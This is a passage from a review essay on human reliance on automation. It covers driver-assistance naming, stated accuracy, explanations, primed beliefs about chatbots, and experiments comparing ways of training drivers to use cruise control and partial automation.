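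In a separate private case that month, a US appeals court threw out an order that had allowed California customers to bring class actions over Tesla's self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026).

The DMV compared Tesla's words with what its cars could do. The cars could not drive themselves when the advertisements appeared, and in the DMV's view they still could not in December 2025. That justifies forbidding a misleading name, but it does not show that the name caused crashes or that a new one will prevent them. "Supervised" reminds drivers of a duty that 88 of Singer and Jenness's 90 participants already understood, and gives no information about where the system fails. Now that the names differ, researchers could compare how attentively Americans and Europeans drive with the system. But they could not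 attribute any difference to the name, because the version that Dutch regulators approved in April 2026 is also more restricted than the American one.

### Claims about how often a machine errs, and why

A reliability claim seems more useful than a name because it can be exactly true. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) studied such claims with a machine-learning model that predicted the outcomes of speed dates. Participants made a prediction, saw the model's and could then change their own. The researchers varied the model's stated accuracy and the accuracy that participants observed. Both affected how much participants trusted the model and how often they switched to its answer, and the effect of the stated accuracy depended on the observed accuracy.

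An accuracy figure can help a user decide whether to rely on an aid or on her own judgement, but it doesn't show her which of the aid's answers are wrong. Suppose she is right 70% of the time alone and learns, correctly, that the aid is right 80% of the time. If she can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, her best policy is to accept them all, which raises her accuracy to 80%. If she instead follows the aid in a random 80% of cases and her own judgement in the rest, her accuracy is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 70% = 78%. The figure also comes from a particular set of test cases, so it will overstate the aid's accuracy on her own cases if they are harder.

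Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) had students look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain with the help of an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance even when this was unwarranted.

The explanation seems to have made the aid's mistakes less alarming by giving them a known cause. If it had helped students judge the aid's quality, it would have raised trust in a good aid and lowered trust in a poor one. Making mistakes less alarming helps operators who would otherwise reject a good aid after its first error, but it encourages misuse of a poor aid. Designers who add an explanation because users "don't trust the system" should therefore first find out whether that distrust is justified.

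### Beliefs about AI models

People can also form beliefs about a chatbot's motives. Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) told each of 310 people that an AI mental-health companion had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives, and then let them talk to it. The chatbot did not vary with the description, but people who were told that it was caring rated it as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. Of those told that it was caring, 88% believed the description, compared with 44% of those told that it was manipulative.

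The effect was stronger with GPT-3, a language model from 2020, than with a simple rule-based program. People's expectations also influenced how they wrote to the chatbot, and its replies tended to reinforce their initial impression. An aid that detects soldiers in photographs gives the same answer whatever its user expects, but a language model responds to the user's tone, so a prime can change the evidence the user later judges it by. GPT-3 is obsolete, and the size of the effect may well differ with current models. Even with a newer model, though, the ratings could not show whether people became better or worse at recognising bad advice, because a conversation about someone's mood has no correct answers to check against.

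Bo and colleagues tested a plain disclaimer on questions that had right answers. It was not strictly a prime, because it appeared during use. The disclaimer helped people with law-school logic questions but not with estimating the number of beans in a jar from a photograph. One possible reason is that people can recheck the argument in a logic question and find the flaw, while a photograph of beans gives them little to check. If so, a general warning mainly helps people who already have some way to catch the error.

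## What should be taught: how the system works, where it fails, or the operator's duties?

Even a five-minute lesson can convey more than a name, so its author must choose what to teach. A lesson for the Ford in San Antonio could explain how the cruise control works, including why its software ignores some stopped cars. It could instead give the speed above which this happens, or teach the driver to watch the road and brake when needed, whatever the car is doing.

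A long course could cover all three topics, but drivers don't have to take one before switching on cruise control, and most will spend a few minutes at best on a lesson. *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (DeGuzman, 2023) describes a proposal by Casner and Hutchins, who drew on pilot training and recommended teaching drivers at least 26 points about the automation, the driver and the driving task. A lesson of a few minutes would have to omit some of these points or cover them only briefly.

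### When it helps to know how a machine works

Kieras and Bovair (1984), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, reported the classic experiments supporting the teaching of inner workings. Their device was a small control panel with switches, buttons and indicator lights. One group learned the operating procedures by rote. The other group first learned how the device worked, through a story based on *Star Trek* in which power flowed from the ship through an energy booster to one of two accumulators, and from there to a weapon. People who had learned this "device model" learned the procedures faster, remembered them better and carried them out more quickly. They were also much more likely to find a shortcut when a procedure contained unnecessary steps.

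Two further experiments explained the advantage. In the first, people had to work out the procedures for themselves, and those with the device model did so far more easily. If one accumulator failed, for instance, they could see that the power had another route. Kieras and Bovair then varied what the explanation contained. The benefit came from the specific layout of the components and controls, not from the story, the descriptions of the components or the general principles. A learner can deduce which switch to set next from the layout, but not from knowing that accumulators store energy.

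*The Effects of Type of Knowledge upon Human Problem Solving in a Process Control Task* (Morris and Rouse, 1985) found much less benefit. Participants ran a simulated production process, in which fluid moved through connected tanks, and had to keep up production while diagnosing faults. Everyone received minimal instructions, and some people also learned procedures, the principles that governed the process, or both. A written test confirmed that the groups had learned different things. Yet neither procedures nor principles increased production or helped people diagnose unfamiliar faults. Procedures made their control of the process steadier, while principles had no apparent effect on performance. The result for unfamiliar faults is more surprising, because structural models are supposed to be most useful for diagnosing them.

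The two results are compatible if an explanation's usefulness depends on how easily a person can turn it into an action. The control panel had few parts, and each fact about the layout implied a step. In a process with many connected tanks, changing one affects several others over time, and the operator cannot work out from a general principle which valve to adjust now. This explanation comes after the fact, but it fits what Kieras and Bovair found when they varied the content.

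Structural knowledge should therefore help when an operator can use it to infer an action that no procedure covers. A driver who has learned only that the Ford ignores stopped cars when it is travelling above 65 mph does not know what it will do when the car in front of her brakes to a halt. If she also knows that the software ignores only vehicles that the sensors have never registered as moving, she can infer that it should respond to a car it has been following. For a queue that comes into view far ahead, she would also need to know whether the sensors detected the last car before it stopped. She can't tell that from the driver's seat, so she should brake.

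Even this short chain of reasoning takes time. A plant controller may have several minutes to think through a fault, but the driver in Culver City had three to four seconds. DeGuzman describes an experiment by Boelhouwer and colleagues (2019), who gave some drivers an explanation of a car's sensors and their ranges. These drivers were no better than uninformed ones at deciding when they would have to take over. Boelhouwer and colleagues suspected that drivers had difficulty remembering and applying the explanation as the traffic changed.

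### An explanation that may have backfired

Rismani and colleagues tested the effect of explaining an AI writing assistant's inner workings to its users. They recruited 48 people in Montréal, mostly young adults, who knew little about such tools. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute video that covered the same material and also explained how the assistant produces its suggestions. A language model continues the text in the editor, and software filters the results before the user sees them. Anything the user types into a separate "Instruction Box" goes to the same model along with the letter.

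Participants then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer-service job. Whenever they pressed Tab, the assistant offered up to five suggestions. The researchers had set it to put a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five.

| | Video on use only | Video on use and inner workings |
|---|---|---|
| Knew that software filters the suggestions | 21% | 79% |
| Knew that the letter and the Instruction Box go to the same model | 25% | 67% |
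| Suggestions accepted per 100 requests | 65 | 69 |
| Accepted suggestions that contained a planted mistake | 15% | 23% |
| Accepted mistakes per 1,000 words of the letter | 6 | 11 |
| Rating of ease of use (out of 5) | 3.9 | 4.4 |

People who watched the longer video clearly learned more about the assistant, but their finished letters contained about two-thirds of a standard deviation more errors per word, as counted by the grammar checker Grammarly. The researchers had predicted the opposite. They had also expected people who understood the assistant to steer it more actively, but found no reliable difference in any measure of control. Both groups asked for suggestions, accepted them, edited them and wrote instructions at similar rates, and wrote similar shares of the letter themselves. The researchers' ratings of the letters' relevance, flow and tone did not differ between the groups either.

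The people who had seen the longer video seem to have chosen less carefully among the suggestions. Their extra errors do not look like a general shift towards acceptance, because the groups accepted suggestions about equally often. Both groups were screening the suggestions to some extent, since fewer than 40% of those they accepted contained a mistake, and 40% is the rate expected from picking at random.

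Rismani and colleagues suggest overtrust as one interpretation. The explanation may have made the assistant seem competent, so that people read its suggestions less critically. But they did not measure trust directly, and the higher rating for ease of use is only weak support because the difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of ratings they compared. They also suggest that these participants may have paid more attention to what a suggestion said than to its spelling and grammar.

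There are good reasons to doubt that the explanation did any harm:

- In a pilot with eight people, the result pointed the other way. Mistakes appeared in 22% of the suggestions accepted by people who had learned only how to use the assistant, and in 11% of those accepted by people who had also learned how it works. The researchers used the size of this difference to decide how many people to recruit, and then found the reverse.
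- The analysis of accepted mistakes was exploratory, and the researchers did not correct it for multiple comparisons. The difference between 15% and 23% is not statistically reliable by itself.
- Two-thirds of the people who saw the shorter video were native English speakers, compared with 42% of the others. When the researchers took native language into account, the difference in accepted mistakes per word was no longer reliable either. They report no such check for the errors in the finished letters.
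- One video was more than twice as long as the other. Some viewers may have tired of it: 21% of them then got the easiest question wrong, about whether the assistant uses AI at all, which everyone in the other group answered correctly. Rismani and colleagues think that they misread the question. A nine-minute video without the explanation would have shown whether length mattered.

Even if the harm was a fluke, the experiment showed no sign of a benefit, and Kieras and Bovair's results suggest why. A writer cannot deduce which suggestion contains a mistake from knowing how filters or language models work. The researchers had planted the mistakes at random, so the only way to find them was to read each sentence. The explanation did give people a reason to write more detailed instructions in the Instruction Box, since they knew a language model would read them, and some did. One asked the assistant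 to "weave" in particular jobs, whereas people in the other group tended to type short cues such as "use positive language". But this difference rested on only a few cases.

### Forty-one limitations or two crashes

Most lessons for drivers list situations in which the system may fail, as owner's manuals do. DeGuzman doubted that this was the best use of a driver's time. Such lists are long, and people forget limitations they never encounter. In DeGuzman's survey of 364 drivers in the United States and Canada, knowledge of the systems was related to trust among people who had never used them, but not among people who owned them. The alternative was to teach drivers their duties, which are to watch the road and be ready to act, because the system only assists.

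DeGuzman and Birsen Donmez compared the two approaches in an online experiment published in 2022. Some of the 62 Canadian drivers had used adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance, which steers the car within its lane, and others had not. Each driver watched a video of about eight minutes that first explained what the two systems do and how they sense the road. The limits video then covered 20 situations in which the cruise control may not work and 21 in which the steering may not. The duties video showed only two situations, each twice. In one, a slower vehicle cut in while the driver was looking at a phone, and the cars collided. The scene then replayed with the driver watching the road and braking in time.

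Participants watched the same 16 dashcam clips before the video, straight afterwards and at least four weeks later, and each time described what they would do if the two systems were on. The driver would have had to take over in half of the clips, so the researchers could calculate sensitivity separately from response bias.

Sensitivity did not differ between the two videos. Newcomers got better at telling the clips apart after either one, but experienced drivers did not reliably improve. Some of the newcomers' improvement may have come from repetition, because the clips were the same each time and there was no untrained group. On a questionnaire, people who had heard about 41 limitations were also no better at recognising real ones than people who had seen two. But the researchers gave the questionnaire only after the videos, so they could not measure how much either group had learned.

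The limits video did make people warier. Immediately after watching it, they were more inclined to take over, whether or not a clip called for it, and to answer that the systems would fail. A month later, the groups no longer differed reliably in either respect. People who had seen the limits video also trusted the systems less in clips the systems could handle, although average trust in these clips stayed above 5 on a seven-point scale in both groups. These results match the "merely warier" user in the invented example.

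Of the newcomers who watched the limits video, 44% said they were less interested in using the systems, compared with 13% in each of the other groups. The difference was not statistically reliable, but the interviews suggest a reason for it. One participant thought there were "just too many negative possibilities", and another wondered what the point was if a driver had to pay full attention anyway. Such views could lead to disuse of the systems.

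Two other newcomers drew a different conclusion from the same list. They said that knowing where the systems fail would make them more comfortable doing other things at the wheel everywhere else. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had become more specific, which is normally the aim of such a lesson. It is dangerous here because no list is complete, and a driver who treats every unlisted situation as safe is assuming that the video covered every failure.

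Neither video was very effective against distraction. Before watching, 61% of the drivers said they would be more likely to do other things while driving with the systems on than without them. Afterwards, about half still said so.

### What drivers did in a simulator

Intentions are a poor guide to what people do, so the next experiment used a driving simulator. *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024) reports the experiment, and DeGuzman's thesis gives the details. Of the 40 drivers, 13 watched a limits video, 13 watched a duties video and 14 watched neither. All 40 drove with an attention monitor, which showed a red eye symbol when they had looked away from the road for three seconds and beeped after four. A tablet next to the steering wheel offered a search task, much like looking for a song, and participants believed that a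 bonus depended partly on how well they did it.

Each driver faced eight events, such as a car pulling out in front of them to pass a slow lorry. The automation could slow down in time in half of the events, and the driver had to act in the other half. Both videos showed something similar to the lane-change events, but not to the others, in which traffic ahead braked.

The duties video reduced the number of the longest glances at the tablet. Before any sign of an event appeared, drivers who had seen it made 75% fewer glances of three seconds or more than untrained drivers, and 65% fewer than drivers who had seen the limits video. Once the first clues were visible, they still made 84% fewer than untrained drivers but no longer differed reliably from the limits group. For glances of two seconds or more, there was no reliable difference at any point. The video seems to have reduced the riskiest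 glances without stopping drivers from using the tablet.

Drivers who had seen the duties video also took over earlier than both other groups. DeGuzman reports no difference between the limits group and the untrained drivers, so the limits video seems to have had no effect on takeovers.

The experiment does not show that earlier takeovers made driving safer, although they ought to. The smallest gap to the vehicle ahead was similar in all groups, and the 16 collisions were too few to analyse separately. The duties group was more attentive but apparently no better at telling the two kinds of event apart. They took over about as often as the others, and there was no sign that they took over earlier only in the events in which they had to act.

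Their knowledge and trust did not differ reliably from those of the other groups either. This is the reverse of the writing assistant result, where knowledge changed but control behaviour did not. The driving result makes sense if the duties video worked mainly as a reminder. Nearly all drivers already know that they must watch the road, but few have seen what happens to someone who looks at a phone at the wrong moment. Such a video may therefore affect attention directly, without much changing the driver's mental model of the automation.

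The two videos differed in more than their subject. In the online experiment, one acted out two situations with a human driver, and the other showed dozens of pictures, several on the screen at once. The simulator videos were modified versions of these. A video that acted out two failures of the automation might have worked just as well, which would suggest showing fewer examples more vividly. The "untrained" drivers also had some training, because everyone first completed a practice drive with two sudden-braking events, one of which the automation could not handle. DeGuzman analysed more than 20 measures, so some results could have reached the usual 5% threshold by chance. The result for takeover time (p = 0.002) is less likely to be a chance finding, but several of the others fall only just below the threshold.

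### Capabilities against limits

An experiment in Japan, published in 2026, compared explaining how the system works with explaining where it fails. The 55 participants had never used partial driving automation. Some heard a basic briefing, which told them to monitor the road and take over when the car alerted them. A capability briefing explained how cameras detect other vehicles, why poor images in bad weather make the system less accurate, and how the system alerts the driver and switches itself off at its limits. A limits briefing covered much of the same ground but stressed the system's limits, such as rain and fog, and the need to be ready for them.

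After 15 minutes of automated driving on a simulated expressway, the car in front braked harder than the automation could, and an alert signaled the driver to take over.

| | Basic | Capability | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers assigned | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Median time from alert to takeover | 2.7 s | 2.1 s | 2.8 s |
| Mind-wandering during the drive (0 to 100, by drivers' own estimate) | 28 | 29 | 39 |
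| Average age | 40 | 37 | 44 |
| Average distance driven per year | 16,400 km | 7,400 km | 14,900 km |

Drivers given the capability briefing took over faster than those given the limits briefing, but not reliably faster than the basic group. They also spent more time than either of the other groups looking at the car's displays in the 24 seconds around an earlier event, when another car cut in. The researchers had expected the limits briefing to produce the most orderly scanning of the road and mirrors and the least mind-wandering, but found no reliable differences in either. Trust rose during the session in all three groups.

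The faster takeovers are weak evidence that these drivers understood the automation better. Every driver got an alert when it was time to act, and people who look at the displays more may notice an alert sooner. The cruise control on the Ford in San Antonio gave no warning that it would not slow down, and more time looking at the displays would have meant less time looking at the road. The test was also a poor match for the limits briefing, which had prepared people for rain and fog. They instead met a hard-braking car in a stable drive without such conditions.

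The capability group was also the smallest and youngest, and its members drove about half as far per year as the other drivers. Random assignment can easily produce such imbalances in groups of this size, and age could affect reaction times. The published takeover results include 21 drivers in the limits group, one more than were assigned to it, so there may be an error in the data. Each driver experienced only one takeover, and the researchers did not check what anyone had learned from the briefings.

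### Matching the lesson to the failure

These results fit together better if each lesson mainly helps with the behaviour it draws attention to than if one kind of content is best overall. Teaching how the system works did not help with process control and may have harmed letter-writers, but it was associated with faster takeovers in Japan. An account of a control panel's layout indicated which switch to use next. The capability briefing, which explained how the car detects its surroundings and hands back control, may have directed drivers' attention to the displays. The duties video directed attention to the road, while none of the material about the writing assistant directed attention to grammar.

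On this view, limits should be worth teaching when the lesson names the failure the operator will meet and she can recognise it in time. DeGuzman cites a simulator study by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues (2015) in which drivers who knew that cruise control does not react to stationary vehicles took over sooner when they encountered one. Those drivers needed only one rule with an obvious cue, whereas a list of 41 limitations hides such a rule among dozens that most drivers will never need. However, naming the failure may not be enough. DeGuzman's limits video mentioned the kind of lane-change event that drivers later met in the simulator, but it produced no measurable benefit over no training in those events.

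An operator's duties apply to every failure, including those that nobody has listed. But knowing them doesn't help an operator who is already paying attention to decide whether to intervene. A driver who watches the road but assumes that the Ford will brake may wait too long. A short lesson could therefore teach the duties along with one or two failures that are dangerous and hard to guess. DeGuzman describes one test of a combination, by Zheng and colleagues (2023), in which drivers who learned about their role as well as the limits of cruise control used it more than drivers who learned about the basics and limits alone. Adding duties may offset the discouraging effect of a list of limits, but greater use is an improvement only if people use the system in the right places.

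The samples are too small to settle much of this. With 24 people per group, as in the writing experiment, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large by the standards of psychology. With 13 per group, the difference must be about 1.1 standard deviations, which on a knowledge test would mean that the average trained driver outscored roughly 86% of untrained ones. An eight-minute video could teach something useful and still have a much smaller effect, so "no reliable difference in knowledge" in DeGuzman's simulator experiment does not mean that the groups knew the same amount.

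Positive results from small groups are uncertain too. The data are compatible with an increase in cover-letter errors of anywhere from about 0.1 standard deviations, which hardly matters, to about 1.2, which would be a serious side effect. In the pilot, the estimated difference was large and in the opposite direction. A larger experiment could settle whether explanations make people less careful, if the comparison group watched a video of the same length. For drivers, the most useful missing experiment would compare a video about duties with an equally vivid one about a single relevant limit. It would need to include enough events that the automation can handle to show whether people have learned when to step in.

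## Does what drivers learn in training change how they use automation?

A driver can get the same lesson about cruise control from an owner's manual, a video, a simulator or an instructor in the passenger seat. Some of these formats cost far more than others, so it matters whether they change anything besides quiz scores. Researchers have measured what drivers know after training, when they choose to switch the system on or off, and how they respond when it fails. Training that improves one of these outcomes does not necessarily improve the others.

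### Every format raises test scores

*Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding of and Performance* (Zhang, Kim and Brennan, 2025) describes two experiments, each with 60 drivers, run for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity. The lessons covered adaptive cruise control, lane-keeping assistance that steers only when the car drifts towards the edge of its lane, and partial automation.

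In the first experiment, everyone took a test, watched a video about the systems and their limits, and then took the same test again. One group of 20 had only this training. Another group's video also covered drivers' own failings, such as overtrust and distraction. For the third group, a computer marked the first test and showed the right answers, and the experimenter explained their mistakes.

All three groups improved. On cruise control, the feedback group improved most, with its average score rising from 62% to 91%, while the other groups went from 70% to 82% and from 75% to 86%. Gains on the other two systems were similar in all groups. The feedback group's larger gain is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had already given this group the answers to the questions in the final test. It also started with the lowest score, so it had the most room to improve. New questions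 in the final test would have shown whether feedback improved people's understanding or only their memory for the answers.

The second experiment compared four training formats. Two groups of 15 learned from a video. One group only watched it, while the other also answered questions about driving scenes along the way. The other two groups learned in a Hyundai on a one-mile test track, with barrels to represent roadworks and a sharp curve. An experimenter drove one of these groups round three times, once for each system, and sat beside participants in the other group while they drove.

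| | Video, watching | Video, answering questions | In the car, watching | In the car, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test score before training | 71% | 76% | 79% | 74% |
| Test score after training | 85% | 89% | 93% | 89% |
| Correct decisions to switch off, in a simulator | 71% | 70% | 67% | 68% |
| Trust in the systems (12 to 84) | 58 | 66 | 62 | 52 |

The scores in the table are averages across the three systems. Zhang, Kim and Brennan conclude that people learned more in the car than from a video, but this depends on a statistical adjustment for prior knowledge and background. Without the adjustment, every group gained about 14 percentage points. The adjustment is reasonable, since people who start with a high score have less left to learn. Even so, the two in-car groups finished only slightly ahead, at 91% against 87%, and their lesson required a test track, a car and an instructor.

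Zhang and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared three ways to teach drivers about cruise control and lane-keeping systems: owner's manuals, a tablet lesson with short texts and pictures, and practice in a simulator. The 36 drivers were middle-aged or older, had never used the systems, and each spent about 30 minutes on one format. The simulator group drove through eight situations in which either system may fail, such as a stationary vehicle, a motorcycle ahead or faded lane markings.

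Immediately after training, the tablet group had gained about 18 percentage points more than the manual group on the multiple-choice questions, while the simulator group had gained 17 points less than the manual group on the true-or-false questions. When the drivers returned within a week, neither difference was reliable, and all three groups still scored far better than before training. A written quiz may favour people who have just read similar sentences, and someone who has driven towards a parked car in a simulator could have learned something that the quiz does not test.

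### The decision to switch off

After their lessons, the drivers in both Pennsylvania experiments drove in a simulator. On each short drive, they had to switch on a particular system, then switch it off when they thought it had reached its limits. In the first experiment, the three groups decided correctly between 68% and 72% of the time. The drivers given feedback had the best test scores, but they did not make better decisions in the simulator.

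The results of the second experiment were just as even. The video groups made 190 correct decisions out of 270, and the in-car groups made 182 out of 270. The difference of three percentage points has a margin of error of at least eight points either way, so in-car training is unlikely to have a large benefit over video, though it could have a small one.

No training format beat the others in these experiments, but training may still have improved drivers' decisions. The experiments could not test this because neither had an untrained group, and no drivers made decisions in the simulator before the lesson.

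The decisions were also an imperfect measure of safe driving. In the first experiment, the systems kept working in every situation, including those the lesson had described as beyond their limits. Some participants said later that they had left a system on because they saw nothing wrong with it. In fog, a driver can also leave lane-keeping assistance on and steer for herself, as many people would on a real road. The researchers had to count that as an error, because they judged whether she had recognised the limit by whether she turned the system off.

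Drivers seem to have responded more to visible danger than to the limits they had learned. In the first experiment, 98% acted correctly in heavy traffic, but only 43% switched off cruise control for a dark tunnel. In the second, only ten of the 60 drivers switched off lane-keeping assistance when the vehicle ahead covered a lane line, although their average test score on that system was about 90%. A queue of slow cars looks dangerous to anyone, but to see why a covered line matters, a driver has to remember that the system follows the lines and notice that one is hidden.

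Some drivers relied on the automation too little. In the first experiment, only 58% correctly decided to leave the partial automation on for a moderate highway bend that it could handle. All nine drives in the second experiment required switching the automation off, so a driver who distrusted every system would have been right every time.

Zhang, Kim and Brennan suggest that in-car training may help most in situations like those on the test track, but the evidence for this is thin. On a sharp curve, 29 of the 30 in-car trainees switched off partial automation, compared with 23 of the 30 video trainees. But the groups barely differed with cruise control on a sharp curve, which 18 in-car and 19 video trainees switched off, or with partial automation in a construction zone, which 18 in-car and 17 video trainees switched off. The researchers also tentatively suggest that video prepares people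 for a wider range of situations, but this depends heavily on one scenario, the tunnel, where 24 video trainees and 17 in-car trainees switched the automation off.

People who had driven the Hyundai themselves trusted the systems much less (a score of 52) than people who had answered questions during a video (66). An hour of trying out unfamiliar buttons may have lowered their confidence. Yet the two groups made almost the same share of correct decisions, so the difference in trust did not lead to a difference in reliance.

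### A comparison with no training

Merriman and colleagues included an untrained group in their British simulator experiment on when drivers switch automation on. The imaginary car could drive itself on a good motorway but not in bad conditions. The 15 untrained drivers heard only a short description of what it could do. Another 15 read a nine-page owner's manual, and the last 15 completed a video package. The package contained text about safe and unsafe conditions, 20 clips of road scenes with questions and written feedback, and an acronym for the steps for switching the automation on.

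Each driver then completed five motorway drives. An alert signalled that the automation was available, and the driver had two minutes to decide whether to use it. Two of the drives were suitable for automation and three were not. The researchers created the glare for one drive by putting a torch on the car's roof and pointing it at the screen.

| Drivers who switched the automation on (of 15) | No training | Owner's manual | Video package |
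|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable: open countryside | 13 | 11 | 13 |
| Suitable: built-up area, more traffic | 14 | 13 | 14 |
| Unsuitable: potholes | 11 | 8 | 10 |
| Unsuitable: debris on the road | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Unsuitable: glare | 12 | 1 | 2 |

Untrained drivers switched the automation on in 29 of their 45 unsuitable drives, compared with 14 for the manual group and 15 for the video group. Both kinds of training therefore roughly halved unsafe activations, and there was no sign that one worked better than the other. This is compatible with the Pennsylvania results. Training may improve decisions considerably even if its format makes little difference.

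The video group used the automation in 27 of its 30 suitable drives, exactly as often as the untrained group, so these drivers had not simply become warier. If the drives in each group are pooled, sensitivity (d′) is about 0.9 without training, 1.3 with the manual and 1.7 with the package. The package's higher figure is no reason to prefer it to the manual, because the difference comes from only three more refusals on suitable drives in the manual group.

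Most of the improvement came from the drive with glare, which accounts for 11 of the 15 unsafe activations that the manual seems to have prevented and 10 of the 14 that the package seems to have prevented. On the other two unsuitable drives, untrained drivers switched the automation on 17 times out of 30, and each trained group did so 13 times.

The reasons drivers gave help explain the pattern. In the glare, some untrained drivers thought the automation would work if they could see well enough themselves, and others thought its sensors would see better than they did. They noticed the glare but did not know how it affected the automation, and one sentence in a lesson could correct that. Debris already looked dangerous, so a lesson had less to add. Most drivers who made a mistake with debris saw the first obstacle and switched the automation on after passing it, without expecting another.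 Many drivers may not have noticed the potholes, in which case knowing that potholes are a problem would not have helped.

This suggests that information changes a decision when the cue is easy to see and its meaning is hard to guess. The Ford's 65 mph rule meets only the second condition, because the cue is hard to see at night.

### What the video package added

Drivers trained with the package did explain their decisions more fully. On the suitable drive with more traffic, 13 of the 14 video trainees who correctly switched the automation on mentioned the weather among their reasons, compared with only four manual readers and two untrained drivers. Untrained drivers talked mostly about traffic and the behaviour of other cars, which had no bearing on whether this automation would work. The video group also found the decisions less mentally demanding than the manual group did.

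Merriman and colleagues interpret the fuller explanations as a sign of better mental models. They may be right, but the video trainees had also practised giving such explanations. After each of the 20 training clips, they had to say whether it was safe to switch on the automation and why, and they answered the same two questions in the simulator test. The manual readers first saw these questions in the test, so some of them may have understood as much but written less. If the video trainees did understand more, it made no difference to their decisions on these five drives, though it might help in situations the lesson does not list.

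The two groups also spent very different amounts of time studying. Both had 45 minutes, and the package took about that long, but most people finished the manual in around 15 minutes and did not want to look at it again. This arguably makes the comparison unfair to the manual, but it also means that its readers improved their decisions just as much in a third of the time. That efficiency depends on people reading the manual, however, and these readers were in a laboratory with nothing else to do.

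An online study by the same team, *What does an Automated Vehicle class as a hazard?* (Merriman, Revell and Plant, 2023), found a clearer advantage for video. It paired 96 drivers by age, gender and how much control they felt they had over what happens to them on the road. One driver in each pair only read the manual, while the other also worked through the clips with feedback. Both then judged 20 new clips. The drivers who had practised with clips improved more, and trust fell in both groups.

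The online test closely resembled the video training, which gave that group an advantage beyond any better understanding. In both the training and the test, 17 of the 20 clips showed unsafe conditions, so anyone who had learned to answer "no" every time would have scored 85%. The simulator results suggest that the training didn't just teach drivers to answer "no", because drivers trained with the same clips still used the automation on nearly all of the suitable drives. But the video training no longer showed an advantage over only reading a manual. With 15 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage. Skill at judging clips, with unlimited time and no car to control, may also carry over only partly to driving.

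### Does more frequent use mean safer use?

The Michigan experiment is the only one of these comparisons that continued on public roads. Within a week of training, the drivers drove a rented car for about 37 minutes, mostly on highways. An experimenter rode along and helped if they had questions. Cameras recorded the dashboard and the driver, and the researchers measured how often each system came on and for how long.

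Drivers who trained on a tablet switched on lane-keeping assistance 1.4 times as often as those who read the manual, and cruise control 1.45 times as often. The researchers' statistical model implies that a middle-aged woman would activate cruise control about 11 times per trip after the tablet lesson and about eight times after reading the manual. Drivers who trained in a simulator did not differ reliably from either group. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the tablet lesson led to safer and better-informed use.

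The counts cannot support that conclusion, because they record how often a driver pressed a button but not whether the road was suitable when she did. A driver who switches the system off before every junction and stretch of roadworks, and on again afterwards, will have many activations. So will one who keeps switching it off by accident, or who is curious about what it does. A driver who uses it once, on the only suitable stretch of the route, will have only one.

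Older drivers kept lane-keeping on for about 36 seconds longer at a time, and cruise control for about 45 seconds longer. The researchers are more cautious about this result, warning that such long periods could be a sign of overreliance. The warning is fair, but the same doubt applies to frequent use. If a lesson makes people more willing to use automation without improving their judgement of when to use it, they will turn it on more often and spend more time relying on it in the wrong places.

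To settle the question, researchers would have to compare how drivers use the system on parts of the route where it is suitable and parts where it is not. A road-facing camera would provide most of the information they need. They would also need an untrained group, which this experiment lacked.

Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of manuals and multimedia lessons, by Noble and colleagues (2019), that found limited gains in knowledge and almost no change in behaviour. But in an experiment by Koustanaï and colleagues (2012), reviewed in Zhang, Kim and Brennan, drivers who practised in a simulator after reading about a collision warning system understood it better and behaved more safely than drivers who only read about it. In another experiment, by Zahabi and colleagues (2020), video training improved women's driving more than simulator training did, while the reverse was true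 for men. Because the result reversed between subgroups, it needs to be confirmed before anyone designs a course around it.

### When the system fails

Choosing when to use automation is a different task from stepping in when it goes wrong. In Merriman and colleagues' experiment, each drive ended as soon as the driver made that choice, so drivers never had to respond to a failure. The second Pennsylvania experiment included one failure, in which cruise control did not keep its distance from slow traffic ahead and drivers had to brake.

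Of the 60 drivers, 54 correctly decided to intervene, but eight of the 60 collided, so at least two must have intervened too late. Collisions were more common on sharp curves, where 12 of the 60 drives with cruise control ended in one, although every group's lesson had included sharp curves among the system's limits. According to Zhang, Kim and Brennan, these drivers apparently either failed to anticipate the curve or relied on cruise control to slow down for it. The report does not break down the collisions by type of training, so it is unclear whether one format protected drivers better.

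Response times are not a good basis for choosing a format either. Drivers who had practised in the car took about ten seconds on average to switch off cruise control at its limits, compared with about six for those who had watched from the passenger seat. But these averages leave out drivers who never switched it off and combine a few very different situations. When cruise control really failed, drivers in all four groups who reacted correctly did so at about the moment the slow traffic came into view.

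Merriman and colleagues' finding that a manual helped seems to contradict *Should I take over?*, in which Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues found that explaining a car's sensors to drivers did not improve their takeover decisions, but the tasks were different. Merriman and colleagues' drivers had up to two minutes to compare the road with a list of named conditions, and a delay had no bad consequences. Boelhouwer and colleagues' drivers had to work out from facts about sensors whether the car could handle what was coming, while the automation was already driving.

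Practice may be more useful for learning to take over from automation. Hergeth, Lorenz and Krems (2017) studied takeovers from conditional automation (Level 3). Before a simulated drive, some people read about the car's requests to take over, some practised responding to them, some did both and some did neither. Preparation improved the first takeover more than the second, presumably because the first takeover taught the unprepared drivers what to do. The unprepared drivers trusted the automation most, before and after the drive.

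Even an advantage that shrinks after one takeover could matter, because on a real road the first takeover could be the dangerous one. Many experimenters also let participants practise before measuring takeover times, so published times may be shorter than those of a new owner who has never heard the alert. But practice with alerts would not help with failures that trigger no alert, like the Ford's in San Antonio.

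### Drivers who saw the obstacle and waited

An experiment by Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) raises the most doubt about whether informing drivers can prevent crashes. On a test track, 106 drivers supervised a car whose automation was highly reliable but not perfect. After about 30 minutes without problems, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag. The automation did not avoid the object, so the driver had to act.

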